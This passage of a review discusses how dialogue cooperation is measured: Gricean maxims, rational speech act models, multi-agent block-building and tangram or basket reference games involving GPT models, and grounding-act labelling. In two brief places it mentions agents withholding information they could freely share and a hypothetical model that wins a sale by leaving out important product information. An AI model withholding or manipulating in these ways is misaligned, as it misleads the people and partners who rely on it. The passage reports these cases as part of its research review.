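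3. The pragmatic listener, L1, reasons backwards from the speaker's choice: L1(object | word) ∝ P(object) × S(word | object), where P(object) is how likely the object was beforehand. If all three were equally likely, then on hearing "blue" she weighs 1/2 for the blue square against 1/3 for the blue circle. That gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

The pragmatic listener favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". The model thus quantifies a small Gricean implicature. Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula combines truth, informativeness and economy, which they match to Quality, Quantity and Manner. Raising α makes the speaker more informative and more economical but does not change the requirement of truth, which fits the priority Grice gave to Quality. The basic model has no separate term for Relation.

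This is hard to turn into a score for ordinary conversation, because somebody must first list everything the speaker could have said instead. Scontras and colleagues call the choice of alternatives an open issue, and Fried and colleagues note that most applications cover a single turn. Listeners also may not reason this way. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) reports three web experiments with one-turn games. The model fitted listeners' choices well, but no better than a simpler model that used only literal meaning and how likely each object was to come up.

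### When an instruction is fully actionable

VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, start from situations in which several people share a goal, each knows part of the solution and nobody knows all of it. They want to know when a hearer can act on an instruction in a way that fits what the speaker privately knows. Let U be the facts that the utterance states, D the facts in the speaker's private information, and W the facts already settled in the situation everyone can see. Their theorem says that an utterance is fully actionable if and only if it meets two conditions:

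1. U ⊆ D and U ⊄ W. Everything said is true of the speaker's private information, and at least some of it is not yet settled.
2. |U ∩ D| / |U ∪ (D − W)| = 1. The hearer can recover everything that needed saying. The upper part counts the stated facts that belong to the speaker's private information. The lower part counts everything she stated together with everything she still needed to state.

VanderHoeven and colleagues link the first condition to Quality and Relation and the second to Quantity and Manner, and conclude that an utterance is fully actionable exactly when it satisfies all four maxims. The first condition is either met or not, since even a very capable listener can't find the right block from a false description. The second can be partly met, and a capable listener may still work out what a muddled or incomplete instruction means. They therefore predict that breaking Quality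 or Relation will make moves fail, whereas breaking Quantity or Manner will produce moves that go through but are wrong.

To see how the ratio behaves, suppose a director has a picture of one wall of a toy building. A yellow block from the picture is already in place, and a red, a blue and a green block are missing.

| What the director describes | Ratio | Meets condition 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue and green | 3/3 | Yes |
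| Red and blue | 2/3 | Yes |
| Red, blue, green and the settled yellow | 4/4 | Yes |
| Red, blue and the settled yellow | 3/4 | Yes |
| Red, blue, green and an orange block that isn't in the picture | 3/4 | No |

The formula doesn't penalise padding that is true but already settled. Mentioning the yellow block leaves the complete message's score unchanged and raises the incomplete message's score from 2/3 to 3/4, even though the builder still hasn't been told about the green block.

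The proof in the appendix confirms this reading. It defines padding as stating something outside the speaker's private information, which is also how it defines a breach of Quality. VanderHoeven and colleagues deliberately allow settled facts, because a director may need to mention the yellow block to say where the red one goes. That is sensible for a landmark, but a director who recited every settled block on her wall before each instruction would also count as fully cooperative, even though Grice's second Quantity maxim was about this kind of excess.

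The second condition adds only a test for omission, which is much less than Quantity and Manner together require. Once an utterance meets the first condition, everything in U is also in D, so the ratio can fall below 1 only if the speaker has left something out. False padding, or an ambiguous phrase with a false reading, will already have failed the first condition. An ambiguous phrase whose readings are all true passes both conditions, as when a director says "a red block goes in the corner" and two corners need one.

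That test is also stricter than the word "actionable" suggests. To score 1, the director must state everything in her picture that is neither in place nor already mentioned. If she says only "start with the red block, bottom left", she scores 1/3, even though a builder who can place only one block at a time has all he needs for his next move.

### Three directors and a builder

The experiment adapts a task that people had already done with real blocks. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) gave three directors different side views of a Lego structure and had them instruct a builder, who alone could touch the blocks. One of the ten groups failed after nearly 54 minutes. The other nine averaged about seven minutes, 190 utterances and 33 block moves.

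VanderHoeven and colleagues replaced all four people with language models, using a text-only simulator that *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) had introduced for the purpose. Everyone could see the board, but normally each director knew only its own wall of the finished structure. On each of a game's 20 turns, the builder either chose an instruction to follow and placed or removed one block, or asked for clarification. Some games started from an empty board and others from a partly finished structure, so the main measure was how much the correctly built share of the structure grew, in percentage points.

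The researchers tested 20 structures, which the models had to build under several conditions. In the table, the same model plays every role.

| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One builder, no directors, all three views | +62.4 (92.2% complete) | +63.5 (93.4% complete) |
| Directors and builder, all with all three views | +10.1 (39.9% complete) | +16.1 (45.9% complete) |
| Information divided, ordinary prompt | +5.8 | +6.5 |
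| Information divided, pragmatic prompt | +8.7 | +8.3 |

A single informed builder nearly finished the structures, so these models could do the building itself. The gain was about 50 points lower when informed directors had to instruct a builder. A newer small model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did no better, gaining 12.8 points in the same condition. Having to communicate probably caused much of the drop, but the builders also received different help. On every turn, an "oracle" that knew the finished structure gave the lone builder three legal moves. The builder in the group had a weaker aid, a tool that interpreted each director's instruction and estimated how much progress it would bring.

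The pragmatic prompt instructed the builder to consider which description was most informative, whether anything was false or misleading, whether the talk stayed on task, and whether any words were unclear. The rise from 5.8 to 8.7 points was based on 40 games per prompt and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), and none of the other seven comparisons between prompts reached it. When GPT-5.4-mini played the directors and GPT-4.1-mini the builder, the scores were 7.9 and 8.4, with no reliable difference between them. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-mini speaks plainly enough for a builder to follow even if it interprets words literally.

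That may be right, but the benefit of the prompt also depended on its wording. The researchers reworded the prompts and tested them on six structures, with GPT-4.1-mini in every role. With one wording, a pragmatic prompt beat a prompt to read everything literally, 6.8 points to 4.5. With another, it lost to the literal prompt, 4.8 to 9.3.

The tool made a more consistent difference. Without it, the GPT-4.1-mini team gained 1.4 points under the ordinary prompt and lost 0.1 under the pragmatic one. VanderHoeven and colleagues regard the tool as a means of pragmatic reasoning because it lets the builder explore what each director might mean. However, it also estimates progress towards a structure the builder has never seen. No human listener would have that help, so I hesitate to credit the whole gain to better understanding.

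Models played every role in these games, and a model also rated the messages. The results show how well certain small models coordinate with one another. Fried and colleagues warn that model listeners only roughly indicate how people would respond, and advise using a listener unlike the system under test. In these games, the directors and the builder were often copies of the same model.

The format also left little room for grounding. In the human recordings, Nath and colleagues found a group that took 23 turns, over about 30 seconds, to settle a single move, which is more turns than the models had for an entire game. VanderHoeven and colleagues also counted a builder's request for clarification as a failed move in their failure rates, so a builder that checked before acting scored worse than one that guessed and happened to make a legal move.

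### Which violations did the damage

To test their predictions, VanderHoeven and colleagues needed a measurable proxy for breaking each maxim. They call all these breaches "flouts", but they mean accidental faults, so "violations" is closer to Grice's usage. For this part they added directors based on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, including versions they had trained on instructions that builders had chosen to follow.

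| Maxim | Stand-in for a violation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | A model judge finds the colour, size or layer of a block wrong | Moves succeeded more often as more of these details were right |
| Relation | The builder follows an instruction about a wall that is already finished | Success fell from 73% to 48% with GPT-4.1-mini as builder, and from 82% to 65% with GPT-5.4-mini |
| Quantity | The message is longer | Length had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.008 with either builder) |
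| Manner | A director gives two instructions in one turn | Removals succeeded at least 98% of the time either way |

The first half of the prediction held, since false and irrelevant instructions led to more failed moves. A stronger builder only partly made up for this. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4-mini cut the share of moves in the lowest band of a six-point correctness score, which covers failures and requests for clarification, from 23 to 9 per cent. The stronger builder therefore made a legal move more often, but it was hardly more likely to make exactly the right one, as the share in the highest band rose only from 24.7 to 25.8 per cent.

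Even these results depend on imprecise measures. In sample games, the most accurate Qwen director named the correct layer 90 per cent of the time when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, but 49 per cent when GPT-5.4-mini was. The Relation result may also partly reflect Quality, because a director that tries to change a finished wall has often misread it.

The second half of the prediction had little support. VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that violations of Quality do the most harm, followed by Relation, Quantity and Manner. But it may also be that the last two stand-ins don't measure their maxims, since a message can be long because it is full of useful detail or short because it leaves out the colour. Across all the directors, longer messages failed slightly less often when GPT-4.1-mini was the builder (a correlation of −0.074). VanderHoeven and colleagues accept that judgements of Quality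 and Relation reflect the harm done by saying too much or too little better than length does.

The experiment's stand-in for Manner conflicts with the theorem. Two clear instructions in one turn are not ambiguous, and when a director has two blocks left to describe, an utterance must mention both to count as fully actionable. The experiment would then record a violation of Manner for an utterance that is ideal under the theorem.

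### Good messages and poor teamwork

Models whose messages are rated higher can do worse at the task. Nath and colleagues tested 15 models as directors, with GPT-4o-mini as both builder and judge. The judge rated messages on questions such as whether they added something new and drew on what only that director could see. The seven proprietary models averaged 0.64 on these questions, against 0.50 for the eight open-weight models. But teams with proprietary directors made less progress on the task, scoring 0.39 against 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

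Nath and colleagues trace this to corrections. Directors that made the fullest use of their private view asked the builder to remove more blocks, often before there were any mistakes on the board. Three directors might each ask for a different block to be removed, and the builder used up its turns removing them. The gap between the removals made and those the structure required accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in progress between models. With 15 models, this evidence is only suggestive, but unnecessary removals are a plausible way for a team to fail even when a rater would approve of each message.

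A low task score doesn't reveal whether the agents were unwilling to help or unable to do the job. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*

A 2026 paper separates these possibilities by automating one side of the exchange between agents. Several models with poor overall results did almost perfectly when software fulfilled their requests for information, so they could ask for what they needed and use it. They did not improve when software made the requests and they only had to answer, which means they were failing to pass information on, even though sharing it carried no penalty. A small bonus for each truthful answer helped these models. Models that lacked the competence for the task benefited more from explicit instructions.

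### Giving an agent Gricean norms

Researchers have also written the maxims into an agent's instructions to see whether it works better. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, did this with GPT-4 in a grid world where a person wants a gem that may lie behind locked doors. The agent has to interpret the person's instructions and fetch the right keys. Saad and colleagues apply the maxims to what the agent hears, and sort unclear instructions accordingly:

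- an incomplete instruction violates Quantity;
- an invalid one, such as a request for a key that doesn't exist, violates Quality;
- an irrelevant one violates Relation;
- an ambiguous one violates Manner.

When the agent detects a violation, another norm requires it to infer what the person meant or to ask. It fills small gaps itself and offers options when the instruction is invalid, irrelevant or ambiguous.

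Saad and colleagues ran two versions of the agent on the same 55 instructions, 20 clear and 35 unclear, across 25 grids. Both versions had 14 worked examples and guidance on common ground and on inferring intentions, but only one had the norms and labelled the violation before replying. The version with the norms chose the correct actions 95.3 per cent of the time, against 74.7 per cent for the other. Its replies were also shorter, averaging 228 characters against 401. In one case, the person asked for "the red keys" when two red doors stood in front of a gem. The agent with the norms fetched two keys, while the other fetched only one.

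This is a large difference, but it may not come from Grice's categories. The version with norms also had to diagnose each instruction before acting on it, and an equally careful diagnosis in other terms might have worked just as well. The unclear instructions were designed to fit the four categories, which real requests often won't. The first author scored the replies. The instructions came from a prepared set, so the experiment doesn't show how a conversation would go with someone who could object or change their mind.

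*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) provides a better comparison on the first of these points, because its baseline also told models to reason step by step. Adding an overview of a theory such as Grice's raised scores on tests of implied meaning by up to 9.6 per cent. Just naming the theory raised them by about 1 to 3 per cent in larger models, which suggests those models had already learned something about it in training.

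These tests cover only interpretation. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) finds that many models are substantially more accurate at judging whether language suits its context than at producing language that does.

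## Measuring joint effort in words, turns and repeated descriptions

Task success measures whether a pair reached the goal, but not how much work it took. A customer who gets the right kettle after thirty messages has succeeded as fully as one who gets it after four. The principle of least collaborative effort is about this difference in effort. To test it, researchers need a task in which two people talk about the same things repeatedly, so that they can measure any drop in effort.

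### The tangram experiment

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs built such a task from tangrams, black silhouettes formed by rearranging seven simple shapes. Tangrams suit the purpose because people have no ready names for them. Two Stanford students sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with the same 12 figures on cards. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, in two rows of six. The other, the matcher, had them in a random order and had to rearrange them to match. The two could talk as much as they needed. The experimenters then shuffled both sets and the pair started again, for six trials in all. Researchers call such tasks reference games.

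Eight pairs took part, and they got only 2 per cent of the placements wrong. Directors averaged 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. On the first trial, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second, he mentioned the skating and the arms again, with a rising tone to check that this was enough. From the fourth trial on, he called the figure "the ice skater". In 1996 Brennan and Clark called such an agreement a "conceptual pact", meaning that two partners settle, for the time being, on a way of seeing and describing a thing.

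One alternative explanation for the drop, that a speaker needs fewer words when fewer figures are left to choose from, does not fit the later trials. On the first trial, directors did use about 4.6 fewer words with each successive position. But the number of remaining figures shrinks in the same way on every trial, so the saving should have stayed the same. It fell to 1.0 word per position on the second trial and 0.4 on the sixth. By then the pairs had descriptions that worked however many figures were left.

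Tiredness and general practice could also make messages shorter. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested for both with 151 pairs who played online. Five of the ten tangrams were targets in every block of the game, while the other five were targets only once each. Messages about the repeated tangrams became shorter and more accurate over the session, much more so than messages about tangrams that appeared only once, late in the game. Partners' descriptions of similar tangrams they had never discussed were also slightly more alike after the game than before it.

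Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs took their result to favour a joint principle because the pairs arrived at the short descriptions by working on them together. If speakers simply produced the shortest phrase that would do, the director would give a description, the matcher would say "okay", and they would move on. Only 18 per cent of placements followed this pattern on the first trial. In 36 per cent the matcher asked for more, and in 37 per cent the matcher added a detail and asked whether it was right. One director struggled to describe a person who seemed to be carrying something like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked if he meant the guy pointing to the left. He did, and he used her phrase on the next trial. By the sixth trial, 84 per cent of placements followed the simple pattern.

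### Whose effort people save

Davies argued in *Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2006) that such evidence fits a principle of least individual effort just as well. A director who offers a rough description and lets the matcher improve it saves himself effort, however much work that leaves her. The tangram results don't rule this out, because the fall from 41 words to 8 covers only the director's words, and nobody measured how hard either person had to think. The matchers also asked fewer questions, so the pair's total almost certainly fell, but that doesn't show that each of them was trying to reduce it.

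Davies tested the principles on 32 recordings from the Map Task, in which one speaker describes a route to another, whose map has slightly different landmarks. Davies coded both what speakers did and what they should have done but didn't. Each move earned points for the effort it took, from one for a brief acknowledgement to four for an unprompted suggestion. Speakers lost more points for omitting moves that took less effort, with four lost for failing to acknowledge an utterance and one for failing to volunteer a suggestion. The route the listener drew was a separate measure of success.

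Total effort didn't fall when speakers described their route a second time. Nor did more effort, whether Davies counted words, turns or points, go with a better route. Omissions did go with errors, and they became less frequent with experience, which suggests that speakers learned to spend the same effort in better places. Pairs whose members did similar amounts of the demanding work also drew better routes than lopsided pairs. (Davies prints the same correlation, 0.820, for this finding and for the link between omissions and errors, so one of the two may be a misprint.)

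Davies read the last finding alongside an earlier experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs, who told some people to learn a route well enough to direct a driver and others only to estimate how long the drive would take. Pairs with different goals did worse than pairs with the same goal, and they talked less than pairs in which both people had the demanding goal. Wilkes-Gibbs thought the people with the demanding goal had flexibly adapted to their partners. Davies thought their partners wouldn't do more, so they gave up and did worse as a result.

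That may well be how it went, but Davies's data can't settle the matter. The study derived the same two predictions from both principles, that equal commitment helps and that total effort doesn't, so preferring the individual principle is a matter of interpretation. The steady level of effort is also only weak evidence against Clark. Speakers gave the same route twice, but to different listeners, and the second listener had heard none of the first conversation. A joint principle predicts that effort falls as two people build up common ground with each other, which the tangram game allowed but this arrangement mostly didn't.

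A repeated game holds the partner and the objects constant, so a fall in words can be traced to what the pair has already agreed. Davies's coding can show who made the effort and where, although someone has to decide what a speaker should have said. Regardless of who is right about people, anyone who scores an AI agent should follow Davies and count each side's effort separately. The two versions of the kettle exchange, for example, had almost the same total but very different splits between the two sides.

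### Reading overlap together with length

The fullest recent set of measures comes from Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. The initials stand for large vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. For each round of a game, they recorded:

| Measure | How they counted it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Percentage of items the matcher placed correctly | What it cost to get there |
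| Words | All words by both partners | Who wrote them, and how hard they were to understand |
| Turns | Changes from one partner to the other | Whether a turn was one word or a hundred |
| Length of description | Content words the director used to pick out an item | Whether the matcher could follow it |
| Overlap | Share of those words that also appeared in the previous round | Whether the description got any shorter |

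The formula for overlap takes the content words of the current description, counts how many were also in the description of the same item one round earlier, and divides by the current length:

overlap in round *i* = |words in round *i* − 1 ∩ words in round *i*| / |words in round *i*|

The result lies between 0 and 1. A word that occurs twice in both descriptions counts twice, and word order makes no difference.

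Suppose a director's first description is "the tall brown basket with the pointed beehive lid". It has six content words: tall, brown, basket, pointed, beehive and lid. Here are three ways the director might describe the same basket in the next round.

| Second description | Content words | Shared with the first | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the beehive basket" | 2 | 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
| "the tall brown basket with the pointed beehive lid" | 6 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
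| "the honey pot" | 2 | 0 | 0/2 = 0 |

The first two get a perfect score, but only "the beehive basket" saves anybody any work. A director who repeats the long version may be using no shared history, since looking at the basket afresh could produce the same words. Length alone is no better a measure, because "the honey pot" is as short as "the beehive basket", yet the matcher has to work out what it refers to as though for the first time. The sign of a conceptual pact is a description that gets shorter while keeping words the pair has already used, and that the matcher still understands.

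Overlap also compares each description only with the one from the previous round. In one conversation that Zeng and colleagues collected, a person directing an AI matcher called a basket the "front facing rabbit with red eyes" in round two, "the rabbit basket with red eyes looking into the camera, with feet" in round three, and "the front facing rabbit with feet" in round four. Counted by hand, the last description scores only 2/4 because "front" and "facing" were missing from round three, although the matcher had seen every word of it in earlier rounds. Zeng and colleagues accept that their measure probably underestimates how far partners converge, compared with careful human coding.

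### People and GPT-5.2 sorting baskets

Their experiment is close to the original tangram task, but it uses photographs of baskets instead of tangram figures and typed chat instead of speech. The director saw 12 baskets in order and described them one at a time. The matcher saw the same 12 mixed with a few others and had to pick them out and put them in the director's order. Each pair did this for four rounds, with the same baskets in a new order each time. Zeng and colleagues filled each role with either a person or GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model when they chose it. This gave four combinations, with 89 pairs in all. The 103 people who took part knew that their partner would be either human or AI, but not which.

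The next table gives the average change from one round to the next. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Director → matcher | Pairs | Accuracy (points) | Words | Turns | Words in descriptions | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human → human | 32 | +4.0* | −74.9* | −4.1* | −36.6* | 0.0 |
| AI → AI | 18 | −5.3* | +10.6 | −0.3 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| AI → human | 17 | −15.3* | −24.7 | +0.2 | −37.3* | −0.1* |
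| Human → AI | 22 | −1.1 | −129.1 | −5.7* | −32.0* | 0.0 |

Human pairs did what Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs would have expected. They placed about 80 per cent of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90 per cent in the last, while using fewer words and turns. More than half of the words in each description came from the round before. Some pairs referred openly to earlier rounds, as when a director mentioned "the one we worked hard on last time".

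Pairs of GPT-5.2 started better than the human pairs, at 92 per cent, but fell to 77 per cent. They used about 1,355 words in the first round, roughly three times as many as the human pairs, and about the same number in the fourth. Their descriptions stayed at about 37 content words per basket, although their overlap never dropped below 60 per cent, which on its own would look like excellent convergence. The second row of the beehive table shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The matchers tended to repeat the whole description back when a person would have typed "got it".

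When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at about 85 per cent and fell by 15.3 points a round, or about 46 points between the first round and the fourth if the decline was even. These directors shortened their descriptions at almost the same rate as human directors with human matchers, by 37.3 words a round against 36.6. But their overlap was falling, so the shorter descriptions kept bringing in new words, and some described the wrong basket. One matcher asked about the band on a particular basket for two rounds and placed it correctly both times, but in the third round the director described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead. An evaluator who looked only at length would have missed these problems and credited the directors with learning to be brief.

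Pairs with a human director and GPT-5.2 as matcher used the most words and turns and had the lowest first-round accuracy. Their directors' descriptions were only about 100 words a round longer than those that human matchers received, so much of the extra talk must have come from the matcher's questions and confirmations and the directors' replies. The director describing the rabbit basket had to confirm in two successive rounds that it had little feet, although the basket was distinctive enough that this was unnecessary.

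Participants rated human partners higher than AI partners on capability, helpfulness, understanding, adaptability and whether working together improved. Ratings ranged from 4.25 to 4.88 out of 5 for human partners and from 2.12 to 3.18 for AI partners. Matchers with an AI director gave the lowest rating, 2.12, for improvement, while matchers with a human director gave 4.88 on the same question. On a scale from 0 (definitely AI) to 100 (definitely human), participants rated human partners about 77 on average and AI partners about 13.

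Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". Their evidence is good for the model as they ran it in the main study, with its reasoning option set to "none" so that replies would come quickly, as they do between people. The prompt did still ask for a short written analysis before each message. When they later ran some pairs with reasoning on, these placed 92 to 100 per cent of the baskets correctly in the fourth round, compared with 77 per cent in the main study. The figures are imprecise, because each setting had at most two runs and one basket is worth more than eight points in a single run, but the steady decline in accuracy had gone. Zeng and colleagues point out that accuracy didn't rise from round to round either, but a pair that starts with 11 or 12 of the 12 baskets correct has hardly any room to improve.

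The pairs that used reasoning were still wordy, with between 1,134 and 1,809 words in the fourth round. At the highest reasoning setting, the words in the director's descriptions fell by about half, from 663 to 327, but the total fell only from 1,981 to 1,809. If that held up over more runs, it would suggest that the director was learning to be brief but the conversation was still full of confirmations. No person took part in these follow-ups, so they don't show whether reasoning would have helped the human matchers.

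The prompts may have contributed too. At the start of each round, the model read that feedback from the previous round "shows DIFFERENT baskets", although the baskets were the same ones in another order. A model that believed this would have had a reason not to reuse its old descriptions. The prompts also encouraged directors to get each placement confirmed. Zeng and colleagues tried a simpler prompt without the advice on communication and the written analysis, and accuracy still fell from 100 to 75 per cent, but they describe no change to the sentence about different baskets. Some of the lost accuracy also came from AI directors that went through the baskets in the wrong order, an error that would ruin a pair's score even if their common ground were perfect.

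Other results suggest that it is too early to generalize about models. Zeng and colleagues discuss a 2026 experiment by Jones and colleagues in which pairs took turns describing tangrams for 50 rounds. Pairs of people and pairs of models both became more accurate and more consistent in their wording. Pairs of one person and one model did poorly, even when the model was instructed to write more briefly and more like a person.

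### Succeeding without a shared history

It is hard to tell from these figures whether two agents use the same words because they have talked before or because they would have used them anyway. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. They took an existing collection of spoken games between 42 pairs of people, in which one player describes a tangram on a board of 20 and the other picks it out. They then had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a typed version. The agents had reasoning set to high, so the main objection to the basket study doesn't apply.

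The researchers then assembled artificial pairs. They matched a round in which one pair described a tangram with a round in which another pair described the same tangram at about the same stage of their game, and treated the two rounds as a single conversation. Both speakers in an artificial pair had talked about the figure before, but not with each other. If partners share wording because of their history together, the shared wording should disappear in the artificial pairs.

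Among people, about one in five turns between real partners contained an expression from the pair's shared stock, while 13 of the 21 artificial pairs, whose members had never met, had no shared expressions at all. Among agents, the average share of turns containing a shared expression was 97.9 per cent for real pairs and 98.2 per cent for artificial ones.

This is a strong argument against treating overlap as evidence of a pact, but a weaker one for concluding that the agents had none. Their turns averaged about 59 words, compared with 7 for people, and two descriptions of the same shape at that length will almost always share a phrase. When nearly every turn already counts as shared, the measure cannot detect a further effect of history.

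The agents barely shortened their descriptions, which is more telling. People's descriptions shrank to about 30 per cent of their starting length late in the session, while the agents' stayed near 90 per cent. The comparison isn't quite even, because the software ended a game whenever an agent gave away the code that identified the target. Agents therefore mentioned each tangram only 1.72 times per session on average, compared with 3.93 times for people. But even at the second mention, people were already shortening their descriptions and the agents hardly were.

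The agents used fewer turns than people but far more words. They needed about two turns per correct guess throughout, whereas people needed nearly four over their first 20 rounds and 2.6 over the whole session. Dividing total words by total rounds gives about 129 words a round for the agents and 21 for people. The agents also succeeded slightly less often, in 95 per cent of rounds compared with nearly 100 for people, and their failures came mostly late in the game, when people were benefiting most from what they had already agreed.

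The agents had little reason to save words, because neither their instructions nor their scoring penalised long messages. The same was true for the people, but people find talking and listening tiring. Two copies of one model may also need a pact less than two strangers do, because they learned from the same text and tend to describe a shape in the same way. In Clark's terms, they have a large communal common ground before the game begins. If so, agents should have more trouble with partners unlike themselves. That fits the results from the mixed human and AI pairs, and from the few games in which Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with another company's model, Gemini 3 Pro. Fourth-round accuracy in those games was 50 per cent, whichever role Gemini played.

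### Rewarding success and brevity together

If models ramble because nothing penalises it, training should be able to change that. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, on simulated games between a speaker model and a listener model. Each game had four images, and each image came up five times. The training worked as follows:

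1. At each point in a game, the speaker model wrote four candidate descriptions of the target.
2. The listener model guessed the target from each one.
3. The researchers picked the shortest description that had led to a correct guess.
4. They trained the speaker to prefer that description to every longer one and to every one that had failed.

Say the candidates have 5, 7, 9 and 12 words, and the listener picks the wrong photograph only with the shortest. The method then prefers the seven-word description to the other three. Descriptions get shorter over the game because the listener has seen the earlier ones. Once "the man in the red jacket holding two kites" has led to a certain photograph, "red jacket" may be enough next time, so the method prefers a shorter candidate. It never compares a description with what the speaker wrote earlier in the game, and it needs no examples of people shortening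 their phrases.

The trained models then described images to people, who clicked on the one they thought was meant. Over a game, messages about photographs became 41 per cent shorter while people's success rose by about 15 per cent. For tangrams, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. By the fourth time an image came up, people also responded 52 per cent faster to the photograph model and 35 per cent faster to the tangram model. Response time is a useful addition to word counts because a short message can be hard to understand, but here the shorter messages were easier to deal with.

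Vaduguru and colleagues also trained models on each goal separately. Models trained only for success wrote accurate messages, but these grew 7 per cent longer over the game. When models were trained only for brevity, accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance in a test with GPT-5 mini as the listener. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs would predict roughly this result, since a speaker who saves words by making the listener work harder isn't reducing the pair's combined effort.

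The listeners in these games could click but couldn't reply, so they never asked a question or proposed a better name, as a tangram matcher could by saying "the guy pointing to the left". The trained models learned to shorten descriptions that had already worked, which is one part of what the tangram pairs did. Some human speakers never settled on short names and kept producing long, new descriptions, and their listeners were also slower to respond. An average across human speakers hides this difference, so a model that also keeps giving long descriptions may be far from the average and still behave as some people do.

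### Effort when the task isn't a game

A reference game has one right answer that the director can see from the start, so any words beyond those needed to convey it are wasted. But people often ask assistants for help before they know what they want. Someone planning a holiday may only find out after seeing two plans she dislikes. The messages she writes along the way take effort, but they may also be how she works out her preferences.

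*Completion ≠ Collaboration* (2025) therefore proposes to measure what users gain from the effort they put in. For example, one holiday planner might produce a decent itinerary from a single message but barely improve it over ten more. Another might start with a worse plan but improve it noticeably with each correction, so that after five the user is delighted with it. A test that stops at the first complete itinerary would rank the first planner higher, as would a count of the user's words. Plotting the quality of the plan against the user's effort would show that the first planner suits someone in a hurry and the second suits someone who cares about the result.

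This is closer to Clark than it may seem, since someone who wants a better holiday has set a higher grounding criterion than someone who wants any holiday. The proposal adds that an agent should make the additional effort worthwhile. It also needs a measure of gain, which is much harder to obtain than a count of correctly placed baskets. Users' satisfaction ratings are one possibility, but they miss what users don't know, as they did with Alexa. Vaduguru and colleagues give the example of a model that talks someone into buying a product in very few words by leaving out important information about it. The buyer is content, so the conversation would score highly on a measure that weighs her satisfaction against her effort.

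Effort is also harder to count outside a game. The user of a holiday planner writes little and reads a great deal, and the transcript doesn't show the work of checking whether the hotel is really near the station. Response times would capture some of that work, but they would also include time spent on unrelated things. Many tests of agents use a simulated user instead. Its words can still be counted, but the count doesn't show how tiring the reading would be for a person.

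## Counting acknowledgements, clarifications and follow-ups

When the shop's agent asks "To your home address?", the customer has to write another message, but the question may stop a kettle from going to the wrong building. To count how often AI systems make checks like this one, researchers have first had to define them.

### Labelling each utterance

Clark and Schaefer's phases of presentation and acceptance are hard to use for counting. Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* shows why with two conversations about a railway. In the first, a speaker says "Move the boxcar to Corning", then "and load it with oranges", and the partner replies "ok". In the second, the partner says "ok" after each half. The opening line is part of a presentation in the first conversation and a complete presentation in the second, so a program can't classify it from those words alone.

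Traum and Allen's solution, in *A Speech Acts Approach to Grounding in Conversation* (1992), was to label the grounding work that each utterance does.

| Grounding act | What the speaker does |
|---|---|
| Initiate | Opens a new unit of content |
| Continue | Adds related content to an open unit |
| Acknowledge | Shows or claims understanding of what the partner said |
| Repair | Corrects a possible misunderstanding |
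| Request repair | Signals a lack of understanding |
| Request acknowledgement | Asks the partner to show understanding |
| Cancel | Abandons the unit without grounding it |

The model tracks what each unit of content still needs to be grounded. "Move the boxcar to Corning" starts a unit that needs an acknowledgement, and "ok" grounds it. If the partner says "To where?" instead, the unit needs a repair from the first speaker, and after "To Corning" it needs an acknowledgement again. The model treats each unit as either grounded or ungrounded, which makes it clearer but leaves out Clark's degrees of evidence.

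Labelling transcripts still takes judgement. Annotators will find more continuations if they cut the speech into shorter units. They may also be unable to tell whether a repetition, such as the kettle customer's "So Monday?", acknowledges, corrects or queries what the partner said. Traum suggests that such a check may work as an acknowledgement if the guess is right and as a request for repair if it is wrong. If so, annotators can't settle the label until the agent replies.

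### How often, and at which moments

Researchers who study language models usually work with fewer acts. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, chose three:

- a clarification checks the meaning of something already said, as when a teacher asks a pupil who leads her class, "Oh, like a head girl?";
- a follow-up asks for more on the same subject, and so implies that the speaker has understood so far;
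- an acknowledgement does nothing except signal understanding, as with "I see".

One way to tell a clarification from a follow-up is to put "OK" in front of the question. "OK, do you mean the blue one?" sounds awkward, which suggests the question is a clarification.

They then compared a model with people as follows:

1. They took 100 typed conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity.
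2. Two researchers labelled a sample by hand, with a kappa of 0.72. They used it to develop and test a prompt with which GPT-4 labelled the rest. GPT-4 averaged 0.89 on F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that penalises both missed acts and false alarms. Without worked examples in the prompt, it often confused clarifications with follow-ups.
3. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the human conversation up to that point and had it write the next message.
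4. They compared the label on the model's message with the label on the person's.

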